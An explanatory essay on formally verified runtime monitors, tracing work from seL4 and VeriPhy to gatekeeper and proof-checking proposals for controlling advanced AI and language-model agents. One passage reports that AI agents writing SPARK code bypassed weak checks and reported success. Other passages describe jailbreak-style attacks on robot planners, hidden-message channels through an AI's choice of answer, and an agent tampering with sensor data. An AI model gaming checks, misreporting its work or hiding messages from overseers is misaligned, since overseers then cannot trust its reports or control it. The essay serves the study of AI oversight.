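This is some of the best evidence that a monitor with a fallback can save lives outside the laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence for formal proof. A count of rescues also leaves out the times the system failed to act or intervened needlessly. The task is unusually suitable because the ground doesn't move, the terrain is known in advance, and the same manoeuvre is right in nearly every case. A car in city traffic has none of these advantages. The untrusted controller in an F-16 is also a trained pilot who rarely needs rescuing.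 Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a system should add to people's confidence in a controller and can't replace that confidence.

### Robots that follow a language model

A language model that directs a robot usually chooses actions such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the cup", and conventional software sets the motor speeds to carry them out. A monitor can refuse such an action before it starts, while the robot is standing still, so waiting for another plan is often a good enough fallback.

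Yang, Raman and colleagues tested a monitor at this level in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, a peer-reviewed paper from the 2024 robotics conference ICRA. Their system translates safety rules from English into temporal logic and blocks actions that would break them. It also sends the language model an explanation of each violation so that the model can make a new plan. In a simulated household and on a real robot, the system followed its rules.

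*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests a guardrail against attackers who try to make a robot's language model produce dangerous plans. The guardrail reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. It uses a second language model, which the attacker can't reach, to turn general safety rules into formal ones for the robot's current surroundings. The guardrail then checks plans exactly against these formal rules, even where the second model has written them incorrectly.

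Rules about whole actions don't cover stopping distances. "Go to the kitchen" may be an acceptable plan, but the robot can still run into someone in the doorway. Such a robot therefore needs another monitor, between the conventional software and the motors, to check every speed against the distance to the nearest obstacle.

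## From 2009: proving the monitor's own code

A monitor's code can contain mistakes that make it enforce a correct rule wrongly. Suppose an engineer writes the warehouse robot's stopping rule for a small processor, in millimetres, and stores v² in 16 bits. At 1.5 m/s, v is 1,500 and v² is 2,250,000. Sixteen bits can hold only 65,536 values, so the processor keeps the remainder after division by 65,536, which is 21,776. The monitor then calculates a braking distance of about 1 cm instead of the true 1.125 m, so it would let the robot drive at 1.5 m/s towards a wall 20 cm away.

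A careful reader might notice this mistake in the source code, but a compiler can introduce mistakes that the source code does not contain. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a function that version 14.2 of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated wrongly for RISC-V processors. In *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software*, Khan, Serpanos and Shrobe (2016) proved that their monitor raises no false alarms and detects every deviation from an application's specification. But they describe this proof as a contract that holds only if the user ensures its assumptions are true. They also warn that an application can match its specification and still be vulnerable through its libraries or operating system. A monitor can be vulnerable in the same way, so it needs an operating system that keeps the controller out of the monitor's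 memory.

### The operating system: seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware, so a fault in it can defeat any monitor that runs on top of it. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, while seL4 has only about 10,000 to 12,000 (Heiser 2026, *seL4*) because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs.

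On 29 July 2009, seL4's developers removed the last "sorry" from their proof, a "sorry" being a theorem that the proof uses but that nobody has fully proved yet. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*. It established functional correctness, which means that the code can do only what its specification allows:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

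The proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, because the specification contains no such behaviour. It assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are correct (Klein, 2009).

A kernel that matches its specification can still be insecure if the specification is bad. The developers therefore also proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, which means that a program can't change or learn data without authorisation. These properties carry over to the code. Both depend on capabilities, which are tokens that give a program a particular right to a particular object. On the warehouse robot, only the monitor would hold a capability for the motor driver, and the controller would hold one for sending messages to the monitor. The kernel would then stop the controller from writing to the monitor's memory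 or bypassing the monitor to reach the motor.

This guarantee holds only if capabilities are distributed correctly at the start. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a start-up program that reads a description of which components should have access to what and provably sets the system up that way. An engineer still has to write the description, and if it gives the controller a capability for the motor driver, the program will set up an unsafe robot.

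The developers remove the compiler from the trusted base by checking its output. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog, explains that a tool translates both the C code and the compiled kernel into a common intermediate language. Solvers then prove, one short stretch of code at a time, that the two versions do the same thing. If the compiler has translated something wrongly, the check fails.

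Which proofs exist depends on the processor and on how the kernel is configured. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* and Heiser's blog:

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes, in one configuration | yes, in the same one |
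| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Intel | yes, except a shortcut for fast messages | not listed | not listed |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core, so they no longer apply if a buyer switches on a second core to speed up the robot's navigation.

A monitor with a deadline also needs guaranteed processor time. An extension of seL4 lets designers give each program a budget of processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can never take more than 20% of the processor's time from a control loop. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has proved the functional correctness of the extended kernel on RISC-V. To show that a control loop meets its deadlines, an engineer also needs an upper limit on how long the kernel takes. Heiser's team has calculated such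 limits, most recently for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

### Where seL4 has failed

According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. The developers are reporting on their own product, but the code is public and outsiders have tried to break it. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, visitors were invited to try to take over a drone that ran seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

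One of the defects outside the proofs could have disabled a monitor. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program could remove a page of memory from use, keep its old capability for that page, and call the kernel to do cache maintenance on the page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still in use, so the whole system crashed. Every version before July 2026 had this fault. Even verified configurations had it, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The seL4 Foundation rated the fault critical, although two common frameworks for building seL4 systems never give programs the capabilities needed to trigger the crash. On the warehouse robot, such a crash would stop the monitor too, and the wheels would stop only if the motor driver had its own timer.

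The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems in code that the proofs don't cover, including a number that the AI company Anthropic had reported. This record supports the view that once code is proved, the remaining doubt is mostly about the proof's assumptions. It also shows that those assumptions need auditing long after the proof is finished.

Devices can also get around the kernel's protection. Some cameras and network cards write directly to memory, and seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly. If the warehouse robot has such a camera, a faulty camera driver could overwrite the kernel or the monitor. Many processors have a unit that restricts which memory each device may write to, but none of the verified configurations covers this unit.

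### The compiler and the processor: CakeML

seL4's tools have to check each new version of the compiled kernel. CakeML, a programming language in the ML family, has a compiler that its developers have proved correct for every program it accepts. There is good evidence that such proofs prevent real errors. The seL4 Foundation quotes a study of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, in which researchers spent about six years of processor time on automated tests. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a case of wrongly translated code.

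Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, showed how to use CakeML to confine an AI system. The AI's task is to factorise a number, and a verified program called the box sits between the AI and the people who read its answers. The AI might try to influence these people through its answers, so the box rewards only answers that nobody will read, an idea Kumar attributes to Armstrong.

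Suppose the question is 15 and the AI answers "3 5". The box first checks that the answer consists of two numbers, and gives no reward if it doesn't. It then draws a random character to choose between two equally likely outcomes. In one, the box prints "3 5" and the reward is 0. In the other, it prints only that it has erased the answer, and the reward is 1 because 3 × 5 = 15. Kumar used the CakeML tools to turn this specification into x86 machine code, and the final theorem is about the machine code.

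The example also shows that such a theorem can do little about a poor specification, because machine code that implements the specification correctly also reproduces its flaws. The reward formula tests only whether the product is right, so "1 15" would earn the full reward unless the part that reads the answer rejects it. The box also prints answers without checking them, so it could show people "7 11".

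The proof has several links, and each one shows that a lower level can do only what the level above allows:

behaviours(machine code) ⊆ behaviours(CakeML program) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

If each inclusion holds, the machine code obeys the specification. The last link can extend to the hardware. Kumar describes a small processor called Silver, whose circuit design has been proved to execute its instructions correctly. As a demonstration, the CakeML compiler itself ran on Silver. The proof no longer has to assume that the compiler, the program loader or the processor's design is correct. It still assumes that the external memory works, as do the tools that turn the design into a physical circuit.

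Kumar concludes that such proofs are feasible for complex systems with good specifications, but that developing software this way is very far from how people normally do it. Silver is a proof of concept, and a robot's manufacturer would probably choose a faster commercial processor and accept a larger trusted base.

### A whole chain for one robot: VeriPhy

*VeriPhy* links the physics of a moving robot to the machine code that controls it. Bohrer and colleagues used three provers, because none of them could handle every step:

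| Step | What is proved | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model robot never drives through the obstacle | KeYmaera X |
| Monitors | Any controller behind the monitors and the fallback is equally safe while the surroundings match the model | KeYmaera X |
| Proof checker | It accepts only proofs of true statements, if their arithmetic is right | Isabelle/HOL |
| Arithmetic | A comparison that succeeds in machine arithmetic also holds for the real numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
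| Program | The CakeML program follows the monitored design | HOL4 |
| Compilation | The machine code follows the CakeML program, or stops if it runs out of memory | HOL4 |

In the model, the controller may choose a speed v up to the maximum V if the distance d is at least εV, and otherwise it must stop. Let t be the time since the last check. The proof uses this invariant:

d ≥ v(ε − t)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot can still travel before the next check. The inequality holds just after a check, when t is 0, because d is at least εV and v is at most V. While the robot drives, both sides shrink by v per second, so the inequality keeps holding. Since t never exceeds ε in the model, the right-hand side is never negative, so d is never negative either.

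The plant monitor, which compares sensor readings with the model, uses the same inequality. At 25 cm/s, with ε at 0.22 s and a new reading after 0.20 s, the distance must be at least 0.5 cm. A monitor that required readings to match an exact prediction, as the simplest ModelPlex monitors do, would raise an alarm at every small sensor error. The looser inequality is enough for the safety proof. The plant monitor also checks that t is at most ε, since the chain contains no proof that the program runs on time. If a check comes late, the monitor raises an alarm, but only after the robot has driven for too long.

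The proof of the monitored design comes from KeYmaera X, which could contain errors. Bohrer and colleagues therefore export the proof, which can have about 200,000 steps, and check it again with a separate program that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Checking such a proof inside Isabelle/HOL would have taken days, but a compiled version of the checker checked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

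### Interval arithmetic

The proofs about the model use real numbers, which a computer can't store exactly. *VeriPhy* replaces each real number with an interval of two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. To add two intervals, the program adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

Bohrer and colleagues proved that each interval operation, including those that round, returns an interval containing the true result. For addition, this means that if x lies in the first interval and y in the second, x + y lies in the interval returned.

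A comparison can be true, false or unknown. "x < y" is true if the whole interval for x lies below the interval for y. It is false if the lowest possible x is at least as large as the highest possible y, and unknown otherwise. Suppose the robot needs somewhere between 5.4 and 5.6 cm and has 5.5 cm. Whether that is enough is unknown, so the program uses the fallback.

The program also calculates each result with 64 bits and replaces it with infinity if it doesn't fit into 32. A 16-bit version of this method would have prevented the mistake with the warehouse robot's v². The braking distance would have come out as infinite instead of 1 cm, and the robot would have stopped.

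In the finished program, however, every sensor reading becomes an interval whose two ends are equal, so the proof assumes exact sensors. The robot's laser can be wrong by up to 3 cm in either direction. Wider intervals could in principle represent this error. Bohrer and colleagues instead left a safety margin of about 3 cm in their experiments, which is sensible but not covered by the proof.

### The robot experiments

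The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. It stopped in front of a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle came closer, the robot stopped before reaching it. In simulations, small sensor errors caused no alarms, while large errors and an obstacle that deliberately drove at the robot did.

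The verified code was fast enough for this robot. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the distance sensor through a Python driver. The conditions were still easy, because the robot moved slowly in a straight line and could stop within about 2.5 cm. Bohrer and colleagues also generated monitors for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, but they don't report physical tests of either.

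### Rules about the past: VeriMon and Copilot

*VeriPhy*'s monitor needs only the current and previous readings. Other rules require much more memory. To enforce the rule "refuse a payment unless a manager other than the payer approved it within the last seven days", a monitor has to store who approved which payment and when, match these records against each new payment, and delete them when they expire. Such a program is easy to get wrong, for instance by deleting an approval one day early.

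People can write such rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to individual people and payments as well as to time limits. In 2019, Joshua Schneider, David Basin and colleagues presented VeriMon, a monitor for this logic, with a proof in Isabelle/HOL that it reports exactly the violations the logic defines. They then ran VeriMon and two unverified monitors on the same random inputs, much as Cedar's developers compare their two implementations, and found discrepancies in the output of both unverified monitors.

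A proof doesn't slow a program down, but a simple program is easier to prove correct than a fast one. The first VeriMon left out many of the optimisations in MonPoly, an unverified monitor from the same research group. A 2020 version added faster methods for combining records and handling time windows, each with its own proof. Judging by seL4, a verified microkernel, developers can make a verified program fast with enough work. Heiser says seL4 sets the standard for speed among microkernels, though he helped create it.

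VeriMon only reports violations. To prevent them, an engineer would have to make the actuator wait for VeriMon's verdict and use only rules about the past.

Copilot, which NASA uses for research on aircraft software, is designed for small computers with strict deadlines. An engineer describes how values should change over time, and Copilot generates a C program that uses a fixed amount of memory. When a condition becomes true, the program calls a function the engineer chose, such as one that switches to a backup controller.

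In 2023, researchers from NASA and the software company Galois added CopilotVerifier. It proves that a generated monitor and its description give the same outputs for the same inputs, and that the compiled monitor can't crash unless the description allows it. Like seL4's binary check, it examines each result separately instead of proving the generator correct. This takes less work, but the tool and its solvers become part of the trusted base.

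### What remains in the trusted base

An engineer might want to combine these results and run *VeriPhy*'s monitor on seL4, since seL4 could provide the memory protection that *VeriPhy* assumes. But the two proofs use different provers and describe the computer differently, so somebody would have to prove that seL4's guarantees match *VeriPhy*'s assumptions. Even then, several things would remain outside the proof:

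- **Hardware.** Silver's proof covers a processor's design, but a chip can have a manufacturing fault or overheat.
- **Drivers.** *VeriPhy*'s program reaches the outside world through six functions, which read the sensors, set the motors and so on. About 150 lines of HOL4 describe what these functions should do, and the proof assumes that they do it. A driver that returns an old distance when the laser doesn't answer would break this assumption.
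- **Sensors.** Indoors, against a white background, the robot's laser detected obstacles about 94% of the time. No proof about the software can improve that.
- **Specification.** The model robot changes speed instantly and drives in a straight line. A model that leaves out steering can't rule out a collision during a turn.
- **Proof checker.** An error here could let a false proof through. The seL4 developers consider this much less likely than a false assumption, because the critical part of Isabelle/HOL is small and a separate program can check its proofs again.

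### What proofs cost, and whether AI can write them

seL4's first proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. According to Heiser, it needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. For *VeriPhy*'s proof checker, Bohrer and colleagues added about 7,000 lines to an earlier proof of 15,000. Later projects can reuse that work, since the checker and the arithmetic proofs don't depend on the particular robot.

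Heiser reports that the effort of proving code correct grows with the square of the specification's size. By this rule, a monitor with a specification a tenth the size of seL4's would need a hundredth of the effort, or about six weeks of one person's time. This estimate is rough and assumes the person already knows the tools.

AI may further reduce the effort of verification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a language model with conventional proof tools, which repair the model's faulty steps and finish simple parts of the proof. On a benchmark drawn from seL4, the system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems. But people had already written the specification and divided the work into theorems, which is a large part of the job, and the unproved theorems may contain much of the difficult work.

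Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, completed many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to guide it through the whole project. AI models have improved since then, so they probably need less guidance now.

In a larger project, AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification, and the prover GNATprove checked the code. It proved 49,280 conditions, and the developers estimate that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than it would for comparable proofs written by hand. But for most of the code, these conditions ruled out only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Tests and human reviewers found defects that GNATprove could not detect. Where the checks were weak, the agents tried to bypass them and reported success.

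A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so an AI's proof of the right theorem is as good as a person's. But the AI might prove a different theorem. If it adds the assumption that every obstacle is at least 10 m away, the warehouse robot's stopping rule becomes easy to prove, but the proof doesn't apply in a narrow aisle. Somebody therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions, even if nobody reads the proof.

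## 2023 to 2025: proposals to place the monitor between an advanced AI and the world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed controlling advanced AI with proofs that a simple program can check. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to surpass the best human hackers, scientists and persuaders, and assumed that some of it would be hostile or would work for hostile people. Testing can't give enough confidence against such an opponent, which may find a flaw that the testers missed, whereas a proof is safer to rely on because no opponent can prove a false theorem.

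Tegmark and Omohundro propose that dangerous machines require proof that an action is allowed before carrying it out. A DNA synthesiser, a drone or a chip factory would contain secure hardware that holds a formal rule and checks each action against it, an arrangement they call a provable contract. The monitors for robots and aircraft have to work out whether a command obeys the rules. With a provable contract, the AI can instead send a proof with its command, and the monitor only has to check the proof. Computers would likewise run only proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification.

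### Checking a plan and finding one

Suppose a warehouse has 40 robots, and an AI has to plan their routes for the next ten minutes in steps of one second. Two robots must never occupy the same square of the floor or swap squares. The number of possible plans is astronomical, and finding a good one can be very hard. A program can check a finished plan by comparing every pair of robots at every step. For 780 pairs and 600 steps, it makes 468,000 comparisons, which take a small computer well under a second, even if the planner is a superhuman AI.

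Proofs are also harder to find than to check. If finding a proof takes 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. A prover that can split the problem into two separate halves still has to search 2^50 + 2^50 candidates, or about 2 × 10^15. Checking a finished proof takes time proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a language for formal proofs, whose checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares checking a proof to recognising a needle, and finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack.

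But a long proof can be slow to check. The *VeriPhy* robot's safety proof took seconds to check, which is too slow for a robot that needs a verdict every tenth of a second. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the operating system keep a record of the programs it has already checked. This works for code that runs many times, but not for a new command that needs a new proof.

### Which premises are mathematical

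The plan depends on several other premises, and only some of them are mathematical:

| Premise | Concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof takes time proportional to its length | mathematics | true for systems such as Metamath |
| Nobody can prove a false statement | mathematics | true if the axioms are true and the checker is correct |
| If a finite computer's safety has no proof, some run of it is unsafe | mathematics | true of the model of the computer |
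| AI will be able to write the programs and proofs | the world | much more plausible now than in 2023 |
| Formal models describe the relevant physical and social systems correctly | the world | assumed |
| The written rules rule out the harms that people fear | the world | open for most harms |
| Every dangerous machine has a checker that nobody can bypass or alter | the world | a research problem and a political one |

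Tegmark and Omohundro use the third premise to argue that their plan is probably the only one that can work. They derive the premise from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a system can't be proved safe, there must be a way to violate its safety, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

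This argument gives a good reason to look for proofs, but it doesn't show that every system without one will fail. A proof may exist but be too long to write down, since a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states. For a physical system, the axioms are a model of the world, so the absence of a proof means only that a violation is possible in the model. If a cautious model includes floors more slippery than any in the building, for example, a robot could be safe in practice although nobody can prove it.

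Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of the work that the last premise requires. Their list of open problems includes trustworthy sensors, since an attacker may replace a camera's video, and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it. In one attack they mention, someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which opens a back door after enough repetitions. They also want global standards that stop powerful hardware from running unproved code, which no theorem can bring about.

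They expect that the AI systems people deploy under this plan will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks are too messy to verify. Other programs would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In his talk, Tegmark describes a small success in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used a program to turn the network into Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. Addition is much simpler than the full range of tasks a language model can do. A monitor that checks only commands doesn't need the network to be translated into code.

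### World model, specification and verifier

To prove something about a command's consequences, one needs a description of the world in which they happen. Seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, made this part of a general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each output of the AI.
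- A safety specification describes which of these effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI's outputs meet the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

In the warehouse, the world model is the map and the rules for how robots move, the specification forbids collisions, and the verifier compares the pairs.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model may be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have checked, or a model derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and a proof short enough for people to read at the top. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify what it has not yet covered.

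People are the hardest part of the world to model. In this framework, the model can therefore include a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe whichever of them happens. Shields for robots treat a person in an aisle the same way. A larger set is more likely to include what the person actually does, but it restricts the AI more.

In this framework, a runtime monitor blocks outputs that the verifier hasn't approved. It also compares observations with the world model and hands control to a backup system when the two disagree, as some monitors for robots already do.

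A short calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows why this matters. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose a robot takes ten steps a second and ε is one in 10,000. The robot takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so the guarantee for an hour falls to 2.7%. The robot may do far better, but the proof does not show that it will. A 99% guarantee for an hour would require ε below about one in 3.6 million.

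Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the AI's behaviour for a short period at a time. In this example, the guarantee for a single second is 99.9%. But over 3,600 consecutive seconds, these guarantees multiply to the same 2.7%, unless the monitor detects the model's errors in between and the backup takes over in time.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its Safeguarded AI programme centred on a gatekeeper that checks an advanced AI's proposals against a world model and a specification before they take effect. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, reports in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the programme was funding a modelling language that can express both probabilities and sets of possibilities with no probabilities attached. A commenter on her post said ARIA was also funding projects that could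 test the approach, but agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

Ammann describes one possible design, the black-box Simplex architecture. As in other Simplex systems, a cautious controller stands by, and the gatekeeper only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that this controller could still take over. That is much easier than proving the advanced controller safe, but it requires a cautious controller. Engineers can probably write one for a power grid, but it is less clear what it would be for an AI that does research.

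In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro makes a narrower claim than the 2023 paper does. The AI may run any computation, but it must give the gatekeeper a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The specification must be precise, but it can be coarse and doesn't have to define harm. For a DNA synthesiser, for example, a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would block all others.

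A machine can easily check a sequence against such a list. The list also blocks every harmless sequence that the board hasn't yet considered, which hinders researchers. Omohundro says he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe for humans. But their paper did describe design programs that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", so readers could reasonably have expected more than a list.

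### Bastion: commands as values of a restricted type

A 2024 talk proposal shows how a gatekeeper might restrict an AI agent on a computer. Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, in *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, describe a planned system called Bastion. The agent has to write its commands as a small program, and the program may use only the operations that a policy gives it. In one of their examples, the list is roughly this:

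```
type Cmd a                                 # a command that returns an a
readfile  : path -> Cmd string
writefile : path -> string -> Cmd ()
```

The agent can also chain commands, for example to read a file, summarise it and write the summary elsewhere. But the type Cmd is abstract, so the agent can't see how Bastion carries out a command or build one in any other way. If the policy offers no command for sending email, the agent can't write a valid program that sends email. A type checker rejects invalid programs before they run.

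The type shown here accepts any path, so it doesn't stop the agent from naming a forbidden directory. The code behind readfile and writefile has to enforce that limit, and Omar and colleagues explain how people could prove that it does. They had not yet proved the main properties of the type checker and the executor, but they say they will.

They also use a second AI, which they don't have to trust. An access-control system such as Cedar supplies the directories that the agent may use at most. The second AI reads the task and names directories the agent doesn't need, and Bastion removes them. If A is the original set and R is whatever the second AI names, then

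A \ R ⊆ A for every R.

A foolish or hostile second AI could stop the agent from doing its job, but it could never give the agent more access.

Omar and colleagues consider an agent that manages conservation projects. It might alter sensor data to hide the loss of a habitat, reveal the location of rare animals to poachers, or choose a measure that is likely to breach an agreement on water rights. Bastion can prevent the tampering by withholding write access to the sensor files. Preventing the leak requires control over where information flows. To prevent the breach, the agent would have to prove from a causal model that its measure will probably work, and people would have to build that model first. Even the protection against tampering is limited, because the agent can still write a false report in a directory it is allowed to use.

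### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that formal verification is very unlikely in the near future to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Ammann answered him point by point.

He begins by pointing out that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical world has no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing software, but this didn't prove that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

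Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true of a machine even if nobody can predict the temperature. If a model's limits include everything that happens, a proof about the model also holds for the machine. This answers the demand for a complete set of rules, but it doesn't explain how anyone can know that the limits are wide enough. That still depends on measurement and experience. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she notes that it has no certified limit on its error.

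Dickson next objects that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require enormously detailed data about the state of the person's body at the start. He points out that a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, already took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model which works with ranges doesn't need exact starting values. This is true for many machines, such as a braking robot, which can assume the weakest brakes and the shortest distance consistent with its measurements. The approach fails for systems in which small differences grow quickly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a metre after ten seconds, and soon the range includes every possible outcome. Ammann accepts this limit and says the approach suits scientifically well-understood fields that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical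 grids and supply chains.

The objection with the weakest answer so far is that the harms of most concern are hard to define formally. Dickson asks how a program could prove that a DNA sequence is harmless or that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anyone. Even defining misinformation is hard, because a real photograph can mislead people when posted out of context.

For viruses, Ammann proposes a narrower test than simulating a body. A program would check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but she argues that a virus that passes it can't infect anyone. It replaces "harmless" with something that scientists could in principle calculate, though nobody can yet do so reliably for every pair of proteins. The test also wouldn't cover a sequence that makes bacteria produce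 a poison. Omohundro's list of permitted sequences avoids the calculation but relies on the board's judgement.

Ammann concedes that natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and she doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. A signature can show that nobody has swapped the certificate, but not that the wiring matches the design. Dickson also doubts that AI will help with models and specifications before it becomes dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model and look for counterexamples while people check the result. This forecast is reasonable, but an AI that helps write the specification can also introduce mistakes into it.

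Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, is harsher in a comment on Ammann's post. He calls the programme "vaporware" and adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The remark about monitoring is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but the framework's guarantees explicitly depend on the world model, so it makes sense to monitor whether that model is right.

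### Messages hidden in correct answers

An approved answer can still do harm if people read it. Suppose a million plans for the 40 robots satisfy every rule. The planner can then use its choice of plan to send a message of about 20 bits to anyone who knows the code.

Ammann proposes also requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so each response conveys at most one bit. But a thousand responses could carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text. Another commenter points out that the AI might also send information through the time it takes to answer.

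The proof of uniqueness is also much harder to check than the plan. The warehouse could ask for the shortest plan, with ties broken alphabetically. The checker can confirm that a plan avoids collisions just by reading it, but to confirm that no better plan exists, it needs a proof about all the other plans, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for every problem of this kind. Ammann therefore allows a weaker condition that only limits how much information the choice of plan can carry.

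### Where a weak checker can limit a strong AI

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish rules about an AI's outputs from rules about the outcomes of those outputs. "The agent writes only to this directory" is a rule about outputs. A simple checker can enforce it against an AI of any intelligence if each command has a defined type and a known effect and no command can bypass the checker. Moon and Varshney's theorem has this form, since it holds for every output an AI agent could produce.

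"Nobody comes to harm" is a rule about outcomes, so a monitor that enforces it has to predict what each command will lead to. In chess, an arbiter who knows only the rules can stop a grandmaster from making an illegal move, but not from winning with legal ones. If winning were the harm, the arbiter would need to foresee where each legal move leads, so he would have to play about as well as the grandmaster or rely on somebody else's analysis. The framework requires the AI to supply this analysis as a proof. That could work in chess, because the rules are a complete model of the game. Outside chess, the proof is only as reliable as the world model, and nobody has proved that a model of a city or an economy includes everything that can happen there.

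A stronger AI also makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the warehouse model ignores loads that overhang a robot's edge, so one permitted plan in a million leads to a collision. A planner that picked permitted plans at random would almost never cause one. A planner that looks for the fastest plan will send robots past each other as closely as the model allows, so it may find plans that lead to collisions every day without hostile intent. A hostile planner would look for them on purpose. The probability ε in the formula (1 − ε)^n must therefore be estimated for the commands that this particular AI chooses, and tests with a weaker AI may greatly underestimate it.

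Designers can reduce this problem by replacing a rule about outcomes with a stricter rule about outputs. The warehouse could require an empty square between any two robots. The simple checker can enforce this rule, which also allows for loads that stick out by less than half a square. The robots would then deliver fewer bins per hour, and somebody would still have to measure the loads.

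## 2025 and 2026: verified monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by naming a tool and supplying arguments, such as send_email with an address and a text, and a conventional program called the agent framework carries out the request. The tool call is the command, and the tool is the actuator. Monitoring is in one way easier here than on a robot, because most tool calls can be delayed while the monitor checks them, and a refused call leaves everything as it was. The fallback is therefore often just a message that explains the refusal.

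It is harder to know what an agent's command will do. The command set_speed(1.2) has one effect, but a send_email call may send out text from a private file that the agent read ten steps earlier. Many coding agents can also run shell commands, which are lines of text that can start any program on the computer, so a checker has no fixed effect to look up for them.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check and enforcement

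Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, presented what they believe is the first framework that enforces users' own rules on language-model agents while they run. A rule in AgentSpec names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and an action to enforce:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

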